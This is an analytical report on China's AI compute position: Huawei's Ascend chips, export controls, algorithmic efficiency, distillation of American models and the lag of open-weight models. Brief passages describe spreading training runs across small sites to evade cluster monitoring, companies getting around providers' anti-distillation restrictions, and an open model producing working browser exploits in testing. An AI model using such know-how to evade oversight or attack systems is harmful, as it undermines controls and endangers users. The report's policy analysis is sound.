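Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later.

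Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in connecting many chips together, but this approach has drawbacks. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so nearby chips exchange data quickly while distant ones share links that may become congested. Software has to arrange each job to keep most of the traffic local. India's 1991 supercomputer had a similar weakness. Large systems also need more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well its largest systems perform despite these problems.

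Huawei hopes to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. Many of the tools for this are outside the export controls. Huawei plans to use stacking in its AI chips in 2030, but Nvidia is expected to do so in 2028, using denser dies.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows roughly how much computing power China can gather in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate its size. They identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment, calculated how much computing hardware it could cool, and inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips were inside. Three of the buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

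The Huawei Horinger data center has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent if the Colossus figure is right. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

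China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle. Horinger relies mainly on the 910C, which Huawei made with many foreign parts, so it is not a fully Chinese achievement.

### Running models and training them

Chinese chips have done much better at running finished models, which engineers call inference, than at training them. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working on one task for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Inference consists of many separate requests that a company can spread over smaller groups of chips.

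The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports the company's figures for a two-hour period, when users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and the system then produced about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each request. These results come from DeepSeek's own service, which had already processed and stored most of the input, so other users might not match them.

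*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese finance site CFi.CN, compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with an unnamed competing chip. It reports that the 950DT handled 33 percent as much work as the competitor in processing prompts and 42 percent as much in generating answers. With few users at a time, it was almost as fast for each of them. The competitor may have been one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek's software also supports. If so, the gap in practice is much smaller than the nearly sevenfold gap in arithmetic speed between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. That would make sense for generating answers, which depends heavily on memory speed, because the 950DT has half the B300's memory speed. It would also count against Epoch AI's view that Huawei's chips probably perform worse in use than their specifications suggest.

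Training on Chinese chips is less advanced. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. Several companies have since reported partial successes. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Baptista reported for Reuters in April 2026. A Huawei-led team later adapted a finished DeepSeek model with further training on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Such further training, called post-training, usually needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch.

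The Chinese company Meituan makes the most ambitious claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can handle a full training run at a scale close to that of leading developers. However, the South China Morning Post reported in April 2026 that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

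Software is a large part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips and will accept higher costs on Chinese ones when Western chips are unavailable. By contrast, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's live service supports their view for inference, but the evidence for training is still mostly companies' own announcements.

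### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to make what it used to buy. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), published on a Chinese government site, says they sped up the country's push for self-sufficiency. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly double the 2025 figure. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

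But the growth through 2025 is weak evidence of self-sufficiency. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export rules, versus the 2 million that CSIS reports. The roughly 1.3 million Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 would have needed 2.6 million dies if each used two. TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of Huawei's output in both years, depending on how many were lost in packaging. The foreign HBM was enough for another 300,000 chips beyond that output. SMIC made some of the dies, but Huawei did not have to depend on them.

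The figures for 2026 support the critics better. SMIC makes most of the logic for the Ascend 950, and Chinese factories can supply the memory for more than half of Huawei's computing power, up from very little a year before. It is harder to say how much of this progress the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that China's chip programs began years before the AI boom. But the controls removed the foreign parts and much of the foreign competition, so they probably sped up those programs.

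Supporters of the controls reply that China still makes far too few chips. The analyst forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* does not necessarily show that Chinese industry is succeeding, since a market share can rise simply because Nvidia has left. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off selling its chips globally because it could not meet demand at home. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company brought forward its next training chip by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up.

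Some claims on this side go too far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from the 2026 level would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year. Nvidia's output is also an imperfect benchmark because it supplies most of the world, and China does not need that much.

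ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, and they may lose access to these under the new American rule. Huawei's entire 2026 output would replace slightly less than that amount, and the part with Chinese memory would replace about half. Other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, would help, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce HBM. China's AI companies also want to expand, so replacing what they lose would not be enough.

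Patel and colleagues go further and argue that Huawei would have made many more chips without the controls, because it would have had enough memory. Its factories probably could have made that many, but the chips would have contained Korean HBM, and many Chinese customers might have bought from Nvidia instead. The controls seem to have made China's chip industry more independent while keeping its output smaller.

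The critics' case therefore depends mostly on what happens around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but about 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. A threat to withhold foreign memory would then be much less effective.

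## Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

A developer that cannot get more chips can try to use its existing chips more efficiently. *Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Export rules do little to restrict these methods because researchers publish many of them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. A country with a tenth of its rival's training compute could therefore match the rival's current models in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

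### How researchers measure progress

Researchers can measure how much better algorithms help by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same score. This is expensive at the scale of leading models, so most researchers estimate the gains from existing models instead.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, falling by a factor of almost 3 each year. The estimate comes from an equation fitted to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

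*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 12 capability levels, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of each line is the rate of progress at that level.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
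| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher, median | Pretraining, some post-training | 16 times | – |
| Scher, weighted average | Pretraining, some post-training | 57 times | – |
| Scher, overall guess | The following year | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The last row and the wide range for Ho and colleagues are from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

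The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach a given level falls after someone has first reached it. Later developers know the level is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Leaders have neither advantage, so their methods may improve more slowly.

The data are also thin. Scher's 12 slopes ranged from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000, and some were based on only two models. Without the steepest slope, his weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25, while the median would hardly change. A reader objected that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he had no confidence in the exact number and claimed only that catch-up is much faster than 3 times a year. The reader agreed with that claim.

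The statistical method can overstate progress. Epoch AI concedes that one of its researchers' estimates assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Prices are also a poor measure of algorithmic progress, because they reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a given capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. After adjusting for hardware, the paper finds a rate close to the one for pretraining.

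### Gains that need large-scale training

Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from using more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

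They then compared different sizes of the LSTM, a standard design before 2017, and the transformer, which now dominates language modeling. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the leading models of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the gain could be only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

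If this is right, developers made much of the measured progress by buying more chips, which let them get more from methods they already had. A country whose compute stays flat would miss those gains. But the largest transformers in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that models improved in the year before its article even though training compute grew little, an improvement that scale alone can't explain.

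Better data may make up for some of the missing chips. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They describe the two effects as mostly independent. If so, the combined reduction should be a factor of about 44, but the joint gain they report, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only 15 over six years. Either the effects overlap more than Patel and Han think or the measurements are noisy.

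Selecting data carefully takes far fewer chips than a large training run, so a restricted country should find this source of progress easier to use. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar difference between large and small models in data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Shared methods improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of the sample, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Yet compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while methods mattered much more below it. Among major developers, the smallest model able to reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute by the end of the sample.

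Better algorithms therefore seem to replace chips fairly well for a developer that wants last year's capability, but poorly for one that wants to lead. But Mertens and colleagues relied mainly on one benchmark, and leading companies often don't publish how much compute they used for their best models. Thompson also co-wrote the papers by Ho and Gundlach, so the three papers are not fully independent.

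### A worked example

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, after five years it will be 10^26 divided by 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, it will reach 10^23 after three years.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, but 12 days to perform 4 × 10^23 and three days to perform 10^23. With that reduction, a project that only a few companies can afford would become possible for a university or a medium-sized firm.

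At 60 times a year, the requirement after five years would be about 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in minutes. That isn't credible, so the highest estimates can describe at most a short period of catching up. Epoch AI similarly doubts its own guess of 10 times a year, because that rate would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs are not very different.

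The example also assumes that progress is the same at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers will see slower progress than the formula predicts.

### Rivals use the same methods

Better methods also help the country that has more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that more developers can reach a given capability because it gets cheaper. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more capability, so developers who were already ahead advance further.

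Take a leader that can spend 10^27 FLOP on a model and a follower that can spend 10^25. If methods improve by 10 times a year, the follower can match the leader's first model after two years. By then the leader can train a model that would have needed 10^29 FLOP with the original methods, and it still has 100 times as much compute. The follower's delay depends on the size of the gap and the speed of progress:

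| Leader's advantage in compute | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

These figures assume that the follower's supply of chips does not grow. If it does, the delay is shorter.

The leaders' advantage may also grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has increased about fivefold a year. Leaders can also keep some of their methods secret, and they benefit most from methods that work best at large scale.

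Pilz and colleagues describe an important exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and followers catch up. The same may apply to a dangerous capability. If a model is good enough to help someone build a weapon, it hardly matters that a better one exists elsewhere.

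Algorithmic progress therefore weakens some controls more than others. A rule that applies above a fixed number of FLOP covers less and less of what it was meant to cover, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. A control meant to preserve a lead can still work, because both sides benefit from the same methods.

### Does scarce compute slow the search?

Researchers need chips to find better methods as well as to use them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute finding them takes. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

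About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Even the transformer needed only eight chips of an older type.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, far more than eight chips.

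However, the compute needed to develop a typical new method is rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median by 2028 would be around 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That would be more than many universities could obtain, though still a small amount for a company such as Alibaba or Huawei.

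The study probably understates how much compute research takes. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and Barnett had no way to count them. He also left out later work that confirmed a method at larger scale, and research that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. He counted a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so his count cannot show how much progress a cap would have prevented. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would waste less compute, because they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

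A method that works in a small experiment may not work in a large one. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas that did well in small tests failed in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may also overlook a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Such a method needs testing at many sizes, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by the research organization Forethought.

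A shortage of chips might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a developer with fixed compute might keep getting better at small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. This would be induced innovation, like the search for synthetic rubber, and it would produce methods that suit a country with few chips. No one knows whether those methods could ever match what leading developers do with large runs.

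### Can researchers replace chips?

A country with many good researchers might need fewer experiments, because its researchers would choose and design them better. The elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers.

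In the first model, researchers and raw compute together produce better algorithms. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

The second model counts experiments close in size to the company's best models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

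The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how companies divide compute between research and training, OpenAI's one-to-three ratio in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. As a result, the second model assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though it is supposed to help explain that number.

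### AI as the researcher

AI systems could supply much more research labor. But they also run on chips, so they would help a restricted country only if using compute to run AI researchers achieved more than using the same compute for experiments or training.

So far, AI systems have been better at engineering than at finding new methods. On a benchmark for inventing better machine-learning methods, leading agents are still far from reliably matching human designs, even with strong existing methods to start from and several attempts. In another test, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

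Other tests have used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect let several models work on a version of it without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest. METR (2026), an evaluation group, found that four of the contest's official records between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a human, but it judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

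AI may still save a good deal of human work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this from a fairly vague instruction. A follower mostly needs to apply known methods well, so a restricted country could benefit from automated researchers long before they invent anything important.

### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek's V3 model became the best-known example of doing more with fewer chips. In a December 2024 technical report, the company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. News reports compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

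That comparison was misleading. According to the technical report, the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also based on a rental price for the chips, while the American totals included buying chips and building data centers for many models. One successful run costs only a small part of what a developer has to spend to be able to do it.

DeepSeek did save compute, though. In Scher's data, its V3.2-Exp model of September 2025 used less training compute than any other model at its level, an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Many of DeepSeek's methods came from research that others had published. Barnett listed 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five, and he cautions that developers tend to cite their own work.

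Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Microsoft's lead probably owes a lot to its small Phi models, which it trained partly on text written by other models. DeepSeek was efficient, but on this measure it had no unusual secret techniques.

DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

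DeepSeek still used American hardware. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, and its engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay caused by that chip's slower connections. The software substituted for the faster connections that the first American rules had restricted, but that gives little indication of how DeepSeek would have managed with a tenth as many chips.

### Longer answers and scattered data centers

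A developer can also use more compute to run a model instead of using it for training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and letting them work longer, which is called *inference scaling*, can improve the result. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. The models also cost considerably more to run.

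*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that training a model with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut the compute needed to run it by a factor of about 10. If this tradeoff also works in reverse, a developer could train with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute and use about 10 times as much for each answer.

Inference scaling could work well for a military or research program with a few hundred important problems, but very badly for a company with a hundred million users. It would suit China in one respect, because Chinese chips have done better at running models than at training them. However, long answers need fast memory, which Chinese chipmakers lack most. Inference scaling changes what a restricted country needs chips for, but the country may need just as many.

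*Distributed training* addresses a different problem, which is having enough chips but not in one place. Newer methods let each site work longer before exchanging results with the others. In 2024, Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp. Leading AI companies and smaller groups published further work on these methods in 2026, so larger runs are probably possible now.

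Distributed training could help China combine several medium-sized data centers, but it adds no computing power, so the number of chips would still limit the total. It poses a greater threat to rules that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a developer could spread a forbidden training run over many sites that are each too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones. Monitoring smaller clusters would make inspections more intrusive and the hardware harder to track.

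## Can copying or downloading a model replace training one?

A developer with too few chips can also build on a model someone else has trained. It can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*, or download an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Distillation makes training cheaper, and a developer that downloads a model doesn't need to train one at all. Both methods depend on another developer having paid for the original training.

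### Learning from a stronger model

A stronger "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains a "student" model on the results. The saving comes largely from reuse, because once an American model has solved a hard problem, a Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it without asking again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction for Chinese developers is getting repeated use from one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

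Distillation can work with only a few thousand answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Distillation therefore replaced some of the later, cheaper training, but not the pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for.

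Other projects copied narrower skills. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from the university and the company Meituan used an OpenAI model to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among AI agents. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers who use distillation still need advanced chips.

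The university's researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever has the stronger model. If no available teacher model can solve a problem, developers have no answer to copy. A developer that has caught up with the best available teacher needs another way to improve, such as training its model on problems whose answers a computer can check.

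### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

American companies have complained about distillation for some time. According to the legal site Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and Google later found similar attempts against its Gemini models. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The White House repeated the charge in an April memo, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*).

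On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations the next day.

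Neither government objects to distillation itself. The American agencies called it legitimate but accused the companies of misusing accounts and evading providers' restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

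People disagree more about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory's token count measures how much the companies took, not how much their models improved, so it leaves this question open. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens in pretraining, so billions of tokens could not replace that stage. They could still make a large difference in post-training, where models can improve a lot from a small set of good examples.

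Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, attributes the progress of its Kimi K3 to original work on the model's design. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation, and that many people took this as proof that the companies had depended on distillation. 佘 thought Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October refuted this view.

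Neither the pause nor the release is strong evidence. Two months is a short time between flagship models, and Moonshot could have used outputs it collected before the defenses improved. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) adds that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, where distilled examples would help most. Moonshot says the improvement came from giving the model much more practice across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

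The evidence better fits the view that distillation is one factor among several, since none of these companies could have pretrained a model as large as K3 on copied answers. But the American official may be partly right. If Chinese developers can already handle pretraining, distillation might account for much of the rest of their progress, even though it contributes little to the model as a whole.

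### How far behind are open-weight models?

A country or company that downloads an open-weight model gets the results of training without doing any. But open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed models in capability, and users can use closed models only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and a developer publishing the weights of a model with that score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

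Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on its index, which combines the results of several security tests. In mid-October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

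Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from 2025. In December, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

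| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Release of weights, November 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | Release, June 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4–5 months | Release of weights, November 2026 |

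Much of the difference between three months and six to seven is due to timing. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and Epoch AI measured it just before Moonshot published one. The previous leader, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If they came out at the end of July, as Moonshot had planned, and nothing better followed, Raschka's method would also have given a general lag of almost six months in mid-October.

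The lag also varies by subject. By AISI's comparison, K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind in cybersecurity when its weights came out, about twice its general lag at the time. According to Maier, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it, so part of the cybersecurity lag may be deliberate.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. All of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap with the best laboratories is probably larger.

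It is less clear that the lag has shrunk for open-weight models in general. Raschka's figures for three Chinese models fall from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Llama 3.1 405B, published by the American company Meta in 2024, was only 71 days behind. Chinese developers have caught up with Meta's earlier position, but open-weight models in general may not have moved closer to the frontier.

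### What a downloader still needs

Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 13 of them just to hold the weights. A university or a medium-sized company could manage this.

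However, that is enough for only a small number of users. A company that wants to serve millions of people, or to run thousands of AI agents at once, needs many more chips. China's own chips are at least better suited to this work than to training.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Larger open models can also be cheap to use through a hosting service. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long test runs would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

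Downloading a model does not give the downloader the ability to build the next one. The downloader can adapt the model it has, but for a large improvement it has to wait for another release, and the publisher may keep its next model closed.

Downloading also does little for China's leading developers, because they make the best open-weight models themselves. It mainly helps smaller companies, other countries and individuals. Open weights are therefore a bigger problem for rules meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading widely than for rules meant to preserve an American lead over China. In one controlled test, Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

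### Can companies keep their models' answers from rivals?

AI companies earn money by selling answers, and an answer bought for distillation looks much like any other. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask would not have stopped the university's project, because many ordinary customers also ask 5,000 questions. Companies have a better chance of stopping collection on the scale the American agencies describe, because it involves many accounts and recognizable patterns of requests.

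Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves (Axios). That seems right for future abilities, because a developer that loses access cannot distill newer models. It applies less to abilities a distilled model already has, since cutting off access does not remove them. The developer can also keep reusing the answers it has saved.

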